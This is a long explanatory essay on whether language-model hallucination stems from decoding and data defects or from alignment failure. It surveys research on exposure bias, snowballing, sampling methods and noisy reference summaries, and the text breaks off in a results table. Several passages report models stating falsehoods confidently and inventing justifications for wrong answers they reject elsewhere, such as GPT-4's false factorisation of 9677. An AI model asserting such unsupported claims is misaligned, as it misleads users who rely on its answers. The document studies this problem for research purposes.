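# Is language-model hallucination a decoding and data defect or an alignment failure?

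## What is hallucination, and what would make it an alignment failure?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Hallucination is fluent output that is false about the world or unsupported by the text the model was given. Examples include a wrong date in a summary of a news story and a confident answer to a question that has no answer. Researchers disagree about the cause, but a developer who wants to reduce hallucination has to take some view of it to decide what to change.

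OpenAI's GPT-3 supplied an early and well-known case. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) asked it who was president of the United States in 1600, and it answered Queen Elizabeth I. For 1620 it gave James I, for 1650 Richard Bennett and for 1700 William Penn. The United States did not exist in any of those years, though Lacker pointed out that all four people ran some political entity connected with America at about the right time, so in a sense they were good guesses. The model evidently had relevant information, but it did not give the obvious reply that the question rests on a mistake.

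If hallucination is a defect, the fault lies in the data, the architecture or the method of picking words, and an engineer who finds it can fix it, perhaps by adding training examples in which someone corrects a false premise. The alternative is that nothing broke and hallucination is a failure of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. On this view, training rewarded likely continuations of human text, such as a famous name after a question about presidents, and no part of the process rewarded being right or admitting ignorance.

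Lacker's set-up complicates both explanations. GPT-3 needed a sample of text to continue, so he put five questions with correct human-written answers before his own, all of them answerable. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then rewrote the sample so that the AI in it replied "yo be real" to nonsense. "It's not trying to be right," he said of the model. Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, extended that sample and found that GPT-3 now rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It also rejected a request for the address of San Francisco City Hall and the question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that prompts of this sort pick out unusual questions rather than meaningless ones, and the rainbow question fits that suspicion. GPT-3 could therefore decline to answer, but it is much less clear whether it could identify the questions it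 should decline.

### How a model learns to write

A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers begin with a large body of human-written text and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of each token that actually followed. This is maximum-likelihood training. For a text of n tokens, it pushes up the sum

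log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

That sum has no term for whether a sentence is true. Training adjusts the weights to make false sentences in the training text more likely, just as it does for true ones, and it favours "I don't know" only where a person wrote it. A model can still learn many facts this way, since much human text is accurate and predicting it well takes knowledge. Systems for summarising or translating learn by the same rule, except that each training example pairs an input with a reference, the human-written output that the model learns to reproduce.

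Decoding turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, usually from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold p.

The choice of decoding method can determine whether a falsehood appears at all. When Sabeti used Cammarata's prompt to ask how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 assigned a probability of 35.91% to "yo", the start of the refusal, and 17.50% to "A", which led to the claim that a quoit has two bonks. Greedy decoding always picks "yo", so it produces the refusal every time. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 needs both tokens to reach its threshold, and after rescaling it would pick "A" about one time in three.

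A model with only this training continues documents and does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts paired with such examples. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to imitate text, but the text is better.

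Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The language model then wrote answers of its own, and a learning algorithm adjusted its weights to raise

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model under training and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The second term penalises drift away from π₀, with β setting how heavily. Credit now goes to whole answers that the model wrote itself. It goes to the answers raters are likely to prefer, though, and raters cannot always tell which of two fluent answers is true.

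### Unfaithful output and false output

People who build summarisers and translators can check the output against an input, so their definition of hallucination refers to that input. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies the word to generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. Faithfulness means agreement with the text the model has to work from, which is different from factuality, or agreement with the world.

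Ji and colleagues divide unfaithful output into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, and extrinsic hallucinations, which the input neither supports nor contradicts. In their intrinsic example, a news item reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. In their extrinsic example, a news item says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year although trials have begun, and the summary adds that China has started trials. That addition may well be true. Some extrinsic additions supply useful background, and in open-ended conversation people want a partner who brings up things they have not mentioned.

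Output can therefore be unfaithful but factual, and a faithful summary of a false article will repeat its false claims. The answer about Queen Elizabeth had no source document, so only factuality applies to it.

Usage in the field was looser than these definitions suggest. Some researchers treated the input as the standard of "fact", while those working on question answering often treated world knowledge as the source. Both choices erase the distinction between source and fact. In machine translation, "hallucination" usually meant output wholly disconnected from the sentence to be translated. Hallucination rates from these different tasks are therefore not comparable.

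The survey also collected causes that text-generation researchers had proposed, and four of them make up the defect side of the dispute. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where the model continues human text, and use, where it continues its own, so early errors can lead to more errors as the output grows. Sampling methods that add variety by choosing less probable tokens also produce more unsupported content. Noisy reference texts contain facts that their inputs lack, and a model trained on them learns to add such facts. Parametric knowledge, which the model stores in its weights, can override the input text.

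Each diagnosis came with candidate repairs, from filtering the data to redesigning the decoder. Exposure bias does not quite fit with the other diagnoses because it arises from maximum-likelihood training itself, and one of the remedies Ji and colleagues describe is reinforcement learning with a different reward. Some researchers who treated hallucination as a defect were therefore already changing the training objective.

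### Three senses of alignment failure

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, distinguished two meanings of "aligned". Behaviour alignment requires a system to act as people want, while intent alignment requires only that it try to, which leaves room for honest mistakes. If behaviour is the test, every unwanted falsehood is an alignment failure by definition, which settles the question trivially. At least three narrower claims are more interesting.

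One way hallucination could be an alignment failure is that the training objective differs from what users want. Kenton and colleagues called this misspecification, a gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented. One of their examples was training data. Web text contains factual inaccuracies, so a model trained to predict it has a misspecified target even if it learns perfectly. Ouyang and colleagues likewise called the language-modelling objective "misaligned".

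Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) made the same point in *Truthful AI*. When asked for the nearest supermarket, GPT-3 placed it at the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, a fair guess for many American towns but false for the authors, who were in Oxford. They also pointed to imitative falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, which are probable under the training text because people often repeat them in writing. They called this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the objective itself is wrong, not just how well the model learned it.

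This sense is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because Kenton and colleagues understood a specification to cover many aspects of development, including the data and the training procedure. On that reading, noisy references are both a data defect and an alignment failure, so the two diagnoses are compatible.

Calling a hallucination an alignment failure also implies that the model could have answered better or abstained, but did not. The relevant standard is honesty, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) makes one of three criteria for an aligned assistant, along with helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper describes an honest assistant as one that gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. The assistant must also be honest about the limits of its own knowledge.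 Imitating a humble expert's replies is not enough, because a model that has learned to sound modest may still falsely imply that it can book a flight.

They treat plain error in two somewhat conflicting ways. In the main text, they make accuracy the basis of honesty, so a wrong answer by itself counts against the model. In the appendix, they ask that the assistant always *try* to convey accurate information, and they grant in a footnote that even a maximally aligned agent can err because of a mistaken belief. The appendix is more useful here because it separates ignorance from a failure to use or admit the knowledge a model has. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) later made a similar distinction, describing an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know.

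Evans and colleagues put the distinction formally. For every statement S,

honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S).

A system that never speaks is both truthful and honest, so neither property is worth much without some pressure to be informative. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard because nobody has an agreed method for determining what a model believes, and because training that rewards both honesty and some falsehoods may simply teach the system to believe the falsehoods. Since no system can always be right, they proposed penalising negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is close to "could have done better", though it depends partly on what contemporary AI in general can do. Ouyang and colleagues also could not observe a model's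 beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead.

Finally, training may have produced a general disposition to assert. This claim is about a pattern across questions, so lucky guesses are as much evidence for it as wrong ones. Lacker noticed something like it when he called GPT-3 reluctant to express ignorance. In the forum thread *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, one contributor attributed this to the training data, which makes the model unlikely to volunteer "I don't know" although it can say it. Another objected that people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time. That objection weakens the simplest version of the explanation, but people may still rarely write it in the kinds of text a model imitates, such as lists of questions with answers.

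### Where the senses come apart

Suppose every document about some minor battle gives the same wrong date. A model that learns to predict those documents will repeat the date with confidence. Its objective has diverged from what users want, and the cause is a data defect that a careful editor could remove. But the correct date was not in the model's training data, and the model may still abstain on other questions.

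A model might abstain freely when it lacks an answer, yet get one capital city wrong even though it answers correctly when the question is reworded. This model fails to use knowledge it has, but it has no general habit of bluffing. *HACK* (2025) draws a similar distinction, classifying false answers by whether the model has the correct information in its parameters and by how certain it is of its output. Its experiments consistently found errors that models made with high certainty despite having the correct information.

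A model can also be disposed to assert answers when it cannot do better. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. Such a model may guess at everything because it was trained to, and still be unable to tell which guesses it should withhold.

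The disposition may not need a badly skewed reward. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a learner that targets fluency and trains against an imperfect reward model. Even when that reward model favours truth over falsehood, the learner can settle into either truthfulness or falsehood, depending on where it starts and on chance variation in the data. This result is theoretical, so it shows that such an outcome is possible but gives little evidence of how often it occurs in real training.

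Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Errors in web text show that the objective is off target, but not that a model encodes the right answer when it gives a wrong one, or that it would keep presenting guesses as fact if the text were corrected. Defect explanations conflict mainly with the claim about disposition, which implies that hallucination would continue after the defects were fixed.

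For some years the two sides shared few terms. Ji and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, wrote about contributors, metrics and mitigation, while the alignment papers of 2021, from DeepMind, Anthropic and a group based mainly at Oxford, covered misspecification, honesty and negligent falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues used terms from both sides, but applied "hallucination" only to made-up content in tasks where the input should have determined the answer.

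The vocabularies have since merged, not always helpfully. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) lists hallucination as a main alignment concern and cites the survey by Ji and colleagues for its definition. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) classes it under alignment and safety, but also calls it a structural property of models trained on next-token prediction. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) use "alignment" more narrowly, for the effects of human feedback, where raters prefer answers that agree with them. They treat the argument that training and scoring reward guessing over abstention as a separate "statistical-objective" account, although in that account too the cause is an objective that rewards something other than truth.

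## Does hallucination come from the way text is generated?

According to two of the defect explanations, hallucination comes from the way a model generates text. In one, the model relies too heavily on its own earlier words, so a single mistake can make everything after it wrong. In the other, the cause is the random sampling used to pick each word. If either is right, a model can hallucinate even when it has the information to do better, and a change to training or decoding could reduce hallucination without teaching the model new facts.

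### Exposure bias in machine translation

Exposure bias comes from a training practice called teacher forcing. If the model gets the third word of a reference text wrong, training adjusts the weights, but the model still predicts the fourth word from the correct third word. A model that has only seen correct openings may learn to rely on them too much, and when it generates text, its own bad opening can then determine the rest of the output.

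In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination, which in translation means fluent output unrelated to the source sentence. They trained German-to-English systems on medical text, then tested them on more medical text and on four unfamiliar domains: IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Two native German speakers judged 1–2% of the medical translations to be hallucinations, compared with 33–35% of the translations from the other domains.

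One Koran verse tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." "Do not" is a reasonable start, but the rest is what usually follows those words in a medicine leaflet.

Wang and Sennrich then gave the systems a second stage of training, called minimum risk training. The model produces candidate translations ỹ of a source sentence x, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the expected loss

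R(θ) = Σ₍x,y₎ Σ_ỹ P(ỹ | x; θ) Δ(ỹ, y),

where Δ measures how far a candidate falls short of the reference y. Nobody can sum over every possible translation, so they sampled four candidates per sentence and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. For Δ they used one minus a smoothed version of BLEU, a standard score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with its reference.

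Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and losses 0.9 and 0.4. The risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Making the probabilities equal lowers it to 0.65, so training shifts probability towards the better candidate. The model writes the candidates itself, so it now trains on the same kind of text it has to continue when it is used.

The hallucination rate outside the medical domain fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in a stronger one. The stronger system was trained with label smoothing, which discourages a model from putting nearly all its probability on one token. Both reductions were statistically significant, with 500 translations judged per system. Translation quality on medical text barely changed.

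This is decent evidence that exposure bias causes some hallucination. But even in the stronger system, the repair cut the hallucination rate by only about a fifth, and Wang and Sennrich concluded that exposure bias was "partially to blame".

### Why a bad start goes unpunished

To see why unfamiliar text made such a difference, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that a system gave to correct translations and to "distractors", which were random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens, and after that the distractor's tokens were about as probable. A translation that began badly was therefore hardly penalised for continuing that way. On medical text, the system favoured the correct translation much more strongly at the start, so a hallucination was less likely to start. Minimum risk training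 widened the gap between correct translations and distractors at later positions.

The same analysis explains why hallucinations became more common as beam search used a wider beam. This decoding method keeps the k most probable partial outputs at each step, so greedy decoding is beam search with k = 1. In the system with label smoothing, hallucinations rose from 27% with a beam of 1 to 33% with a beam of 4 and 39% with a beam of 50. After minimum risk training, the figures were 24%, 26% and 32%. The increase is surprising because a wider beam finds outputs that the model rates as more probable overall, and one would expect those to be better translations.

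An unrelated sentence scores lower than its competitors over its first few tokens, so a narrow beam discards it. A wide beam keeps it long enough for its score to catch up. The search works correctly in this case, and the fault is in the model's probabilities.

### Was it the exposure or the reward?

Minimum risk training has the model learn from its own outputs, which removes exposure bias, but it also rewards the model using a score for the whole output. A hallucinated translation, such as advice about driving in place of a verse about unbelievers, scores very low, so the reward alone might explain the improvement. If so, the result would fit the alignment explanation at least as well, since the remedy was to replace imitation with a better objective. RLHF later made the same two changes with a different reward.

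One way to separate the effect of training on a model's own outputs from the effect of the reward is to keep the outputs but make the reward uninformative. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) did this in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* while adapting a German-to-English system to a new domain. Minimum risk training with an informative reward raised the system's BLEU score from 20.35 to 27.08. A related method that gave every output the same reward left the score at 20.35.

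This result is weaker evidence for the reward than it seems. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so the effects of reinforcing every sampled output equally cancel out on average. A constant reward was therefore unlikely to teach the model much about recovering from its own errors. In addition, Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured translation quality and did not count hallucinations.

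Voita, Sennrich and Titov provide better evidence on exposure bias in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). They traced each prediction back through the network to calculate what share of it came from the source sentence and what share from the words already written. Then they made an English-to-French model continue the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped sharply, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long.

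The source's share was largest with minimum risk training in this test, but a much simpler change also raised it without any reward. Voita and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens in the target sentences with random ones during ordinary training, so the model sometimes had to predict the next word from a faulty beginning. Practice with faulty beginnings therefore makes a model use the source more, as the exposure-bias account predicts. Voita and colleagues did not count hallucinations after this change, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 33% to 26% came from exposure and how much from the reward. More training data also generally increased the source's share.

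### How far do errors spread?

Exposure bias is supposed to make errors accumulate, but several researchers doubted that they accumulate much. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) examined the common observation that the second half of a machine-translated sentence tends to be worse than the first. They trained systems to write from right to left. If accumulating errors were the main cause, the left half should now have been worse, because the system wrote it last. In English, German and Chinese, the left half was still better. In Japanese, the right half was better whichever way the system wrote. Wu and colleagues attributed most of the difference to sentence structure, since English tends to put its most predictable material early and Japanese tends to put it late.

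They did find some accumulation of errors. When they supplied the correct preceding words during translation, both halves of the output improved, and the half written later improved more. In left-to-right English-to-Chinese translation, the first half gained 1.70 BLEU points and the second gained 2.64.

Evidence for it was even weaker in open-ended writing. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia and compared how well it continued real text and its own text. Starting from real text improved automatic quality scores by about 1%, and the gain did not grow as the preceding passage lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human raters saw gaps of about 1% in quality and 3% in consistency with the context. Even when the preceding words were scrambled, the model's writing soon returned to near its normal quality, which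 they call self-recovery.

However, none of these scores measured truth. One test passage concerned Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. When the model continued its own text, it made him chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and had him fly large numbers of Japanese Zero fighters after the war. The researchers saw no noticeable difference in quality between samples like this and continuations of real text. That may be a fair judgment of the prose, but a model can recover its fluency without recovering the facts, and in machine translation, fluent text that is disconnected from its source is called a hallucination. The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they appear to.

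The first mistake may also happen before the model has written anything. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, tested how well they could predict the correct translated words from different parts of an English-to-German system. At the embedding layer, where the system turns source words into numbers, accuracy was 39.0% over a whole test set of talks but only 28.6% on sentences that led to hallucinations. They found no comparable weakness in the part of the network that processes words already written. This suggests that the system represents some source sentences badly from the outset, which could cause the first mistake. Exposure bias could then explain why the system does not recover.

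### Snowballing in chatbots

Modern assistants rarely give answers unrelated to the question, but they do generate text that supports their own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models gave a yes or no as their first token more than 95% of the time, before any working out.

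When a model gave a wrong answer, it followed with a false explanation. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. When asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. Across the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when given them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. These factual errors were avoidable, and randomness did not cause them because the models used greedy decoding.

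Overall accuracy was 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, but these figures are a poor measure of either model's general reliability. Every number in the first set was prime, and the correct answer to every question in the other two was "no", so a model that habitually began with the same answer could fail a whole set.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that models snowball because training teaches them to continue text consistently. Unlike exposure bias, this explanation doesn't require a mismatch between training and use. People who write "No, it isn't prime" usually go on to give factors, so even a perfect imitator of human text would try to justify a wrong first answer. The fault would lie in the training objective, and one remedy Zhang and colleagues proposed was training on examples in which the writer admits a mistake and starts again.

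The models made far fewer errors, though, when adding "Let's think step by step" to the question led them to reason before answering. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a snowballed claim, because an early mistake in the reasoning could lead to further false claims, just as a hasty answer could.

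Later models still have the problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's record of its own earlier turns on long tasks. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was by turn 100, and large models without extended reasoning were also affected. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier mistakes in a conversation can mislead models that would otherwise answer confidently and correctly.

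Spotting the error does not always help. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models were given a faulty attempt at the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B then did much worse, even in the runs where it had correctly judged the attempt to be wrong. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without the attempt.

Snowballing is harder to measure in ordinary factual writing, because an unfamiliar topic will produce a run of errors whether or not one causes the next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often it followed a supported one. The ratio ranged from 1.28 to 2.85, rising with model size. Counting only answers that contained both kinds of claim, to control for unfamiliar topics, reduced the range to 1.08 to 1.71. Even these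 lower ratios may overstate the causal effect, since an answer can move from a familiar part of a topic to an unfamiliar one.

More recent evidence also shows self-recovery. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted one step in chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, then made the model continue from there. About 28% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, 27% corrected the error, and 45% reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Under a cruder, rule-based classification, 43% ended in a wrong answer, so by either count fewer than half of the planted errors led to a wrong final answer.

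### Why models sample at random

Snowballing explains why one error leads to more, but not what causes the first one. Random sampling is an obvious possible cause, because it sometimes picks a token to which the model assigned a low probability.

Developers adopted sampling because greedy decoding and beam search can get stuck repeating the same text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% of human text. Given a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model with beam search was soon repeating only the name of a Mexican university.

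Sampling from the model's full probability distribution avoided the loops but produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together carry a noticeable share of the probability. If the tail holds 5% at every step, a 200-token passage will include about ten tokens from it.

Nucleus sampling excludes unlikely tokens by keeping only as many of the most likely ones as it needs for their combined probability to reach a threshold p. That may be a single token when one continuation is nearly certain, or as many as a thousand when many are plausible. With p = 0.95, only 0.36% of passages ended in loops, and the text was about as predictable to the model as human writing is.

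The goal was to resemble human writing, and the evaluation did not measure truth. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero "true" probability. But "true" here refers to the distribution of text the model imitates, in which popular misconceptions also have nonzero probability.

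This matters most for names and dates. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to the right author of a novel and divides the rest among authors of similar books. Greedy decoding always produces the right name. Sampling from all the candidates produces a wrong one two times in five, in a sentence that sounds just as confident. The model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty reasonably well, but that uncertainty is lost when one name is drawn at random and stated as fact.

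### How much falsehood does sampling add?

In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) tested whether the decoding method changes how often Wikipedia supports a model's statements. They had a model with 1.4 billion parameters continue the openings of popular Wikipedia articles, and an automatic fact-checker labelled each sentence as supported, refuted or impossible to verify. Of the sentences the checker could verify, it labelled 70.8% as supported under nucleus sampling, 78.7% under greedy decoding and 84.5% under beam search. Human-written Wikipedia text scored 93.0%, which gives an idea of the checker's error rate.

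Part of greedy decoding's advantage came from repetition, since a model can score well by repeating one true fact. With greedy decoding, 19.6% of all sentences were supported, compared with 13.9% for nucleus sampling. After Massarelli and colleagues removed repeats, the gap nearly disappeared, at 12.1% and 11.4%. Greedy decoding did produce fewer false claims, however. Even without repeats, Wikipedia supported 77.2% of its verifiable sentences, compared with 68.9% for nucleus sampling.

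Beam search reduced factual errors here but increased hallucination in Wang and Sennrich's translations. Both methods of measurement may be sound, since searching for more probable text helps when the model gives high probability to true continuations and hurts when it gives high probability to stock phrases from the wrong domain.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, studied the question with much larger models and tried to get the benefits of both methods. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. Almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" only a few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the threshold p as a sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence it uses

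p_t = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)},

where λ sets the rate of decay and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second, 0.73 for the third and 0.59 for the fifth. It reaches the floor of 0.3 at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

Lee and colleagues measured factual error by finding the names, dates and other named entities in the output and counting those that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. These are their results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, after prompts that were true:

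| Decoding | Named-entity error | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus (p = 0.9) | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus (settings above) | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

The new method removed most of the extra error but moderately reduced diversity. It also made fewer errors than ordinary nucleus sampling with a lower fixed threshold at the same level of diversity. The diversity score is somewhat unfair to greedy decoding, since it compares ten continuations of the same prompt and greedy decoding always produces the same one.

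In the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, named-entity error was 33.3% under nucleus sampling and 20.9% under greedy decoding, a reduction of a little over a third. Greedy decoding also brought back the loops, which appeared in 15.9% of continuations, compared with 0.1% under nucleus sampling. After a true sentence about lung cancer, the greedy continuation repeated the same estimate of yearly diagnoses until it ran out of space.

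The measure behind these percentages counts an entity as an error if it is missing from one Wikipedia page, so a true statement about someone's lesser-known colleague can count against the model. It also misses false statements that wrongly combine names from the page. Text that strays further from its topic mentions more entities from outside the page, so the measure probably exaggerates the harm done by sampling. Lee and colleagues checked the measure against human judgement on 200 continuations. It correlated strongly (−0.77) with the labels of one expert, who was also one of the paper's authors, and more weakly (−0.46) with the majority vote of that expert and two crowd workers.

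Greedy decoding also scored higher on a second measure, the share of output that follows from retrieved Wikipedia sentences, at 31.9% compared with 11.8% for sampling. Sampling therefore seems to make factual errors more common, though exactly how much more is uncertain.

### The errors that remain without randomness

When greedy decoding produces a falsehood, each token in it was the one to which the model assigned the highest probability at that point. Lee and colleagues examined the greedy output of their largest model and found two main kinds of error. The model sometimes confused similar entities, as when it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes a similar type of popular fiction. It also made things up, such as the claim that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister.

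A false prompt could lead the model to make more false claims. After the sentence "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", greedy decoding continued with the same claim about too much red meat, then sugar, then fat. The model was following a pattern very predictably.

So sampling cannot be the whole explanation. But the remaining errors do not by themselves support the claim that models are disposed to assert. The model may have had no better information about Witwer's father, or it may have had the right information without ranking it first. Lee and colleagues pointed to the next-token training objective. Their task also made abstention unlikely, because the model had to continue an encyclopedic sentence, and such sentences rarely end in an admission of ignorance. A decoder can only choose among continuations to which the model gives some probability.

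Better decoding can still remove some errors that greedy decoding leaves. In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) noted that a model can be uncertain about the next word for two reasons. Many words may be acceptable, as at the start of a sentence, or the model may not have learned the answer, such as the name of a film's screenwriter. Larger models tend to be less uncertain in the second case but not in the first. Chang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate how uncertain an infinitely large model would be, and lowered the nucleus threshold wherever the actual model's uncertainty exceeded that estimate.

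They combined this with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one. On Lee and colleagues' test, the combination produced text that was more factual than greedy output and more varied than nucleus sampling with p = 0.5. A model's probabilities can therefore sometimes yield a better guess than the most probable token.

Later work has moved towards checking text during generation. *Token-Guard* (2026) monitors a model's internal states at each token for early signs of hallucination. It works best at a fairly low temperature. Temperature controls how random sampling is, with zero equivalent to greedy decoding and higher values giving unlikely tokens more of a chance. At higher temperatures, Token-Guard's warning signals became less reliable.

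Temperature alone may matter little for questions with definite answers. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) cites a study by Renze and Guven, which found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on problem-solving accuracy. The paper measures how firmly a model has stored a fact by the temperature at which the model loses confidence in its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 barely changed how often snowballing occurred.

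*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether resampling could correct false answers that models gave with high confidence. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of new samples repeated the same false name. At 0.7 the share was 68% for a Mistral model and 72% for a Qwen model, and the correct name appeared in fewer than 7.1% of samples. At 1.0 the false name appeared less often, but the text became incoherent and the correct name did not replace it. The experiment selected for confident errors, so high repetition was to be expected and the figures do not describe hallucinations in general. For these errors, though, neither lowering nor raising the temperature would have produced the right answer.

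## Do models hallucinate because their training references do?

A summariser learns from its reference summaries the probabilities that its decoder uses to choose words. If it hallucinates because those references are noisy, containing details that their inputs lack, then cleaning them should stop the hallucination. Most of the evidence concerns faithfulness to the input.

### How unsupported details get into references

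Researchers usually take references from text that people wrote for another purpose and pair them with inputs afterwards. XSum, a widely used collection of 226,711 BBC articles, uses each article's opening sentence as the reference and the rest as the input. Journalists don't need to repeat facts from the opening sentence later in the article, so the reference may contain facts that are missing from the input.

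*Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a similar dataset. The article says managers at Alliance Boots will cut jobs over two years because demand has fallen. The reference says about 200 jobs will go at the Boots site in Nottingham, but the article mentions neither the number nor the city.

That reference is probably true, since the journalist knew both facts. A model can learn from it that a summary about job cuts should include a number and a place, but not how many jobs other companies will cut. An unfaithful but factual reference can therefore teach a model to write summaries that are both unfaithful and false.

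Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found an example of this with medical abstracts. Some references included the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that wasn't in the input. Models learned to write the phrase and filled in wrong dates.

Other fields have the same problem. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) reports that in one dataset of tables paired with text from the internet, 62% of references mention something missing from the table. Radiologists often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, and *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) explains that models trained on their reports therefore refer to earlier reports that do not exist.

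### Journalists and models on the same articles

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how closely models' hallucinations correspond to those in their references. For each of 500 XSum articles, three annotators checked the reference and four models' summaries against the article. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one word in it as unsupported. Hallucinations were classed as intrinsic if they misrepresented the article and extrinsic if they added to it.

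| Summary by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist (the reference) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

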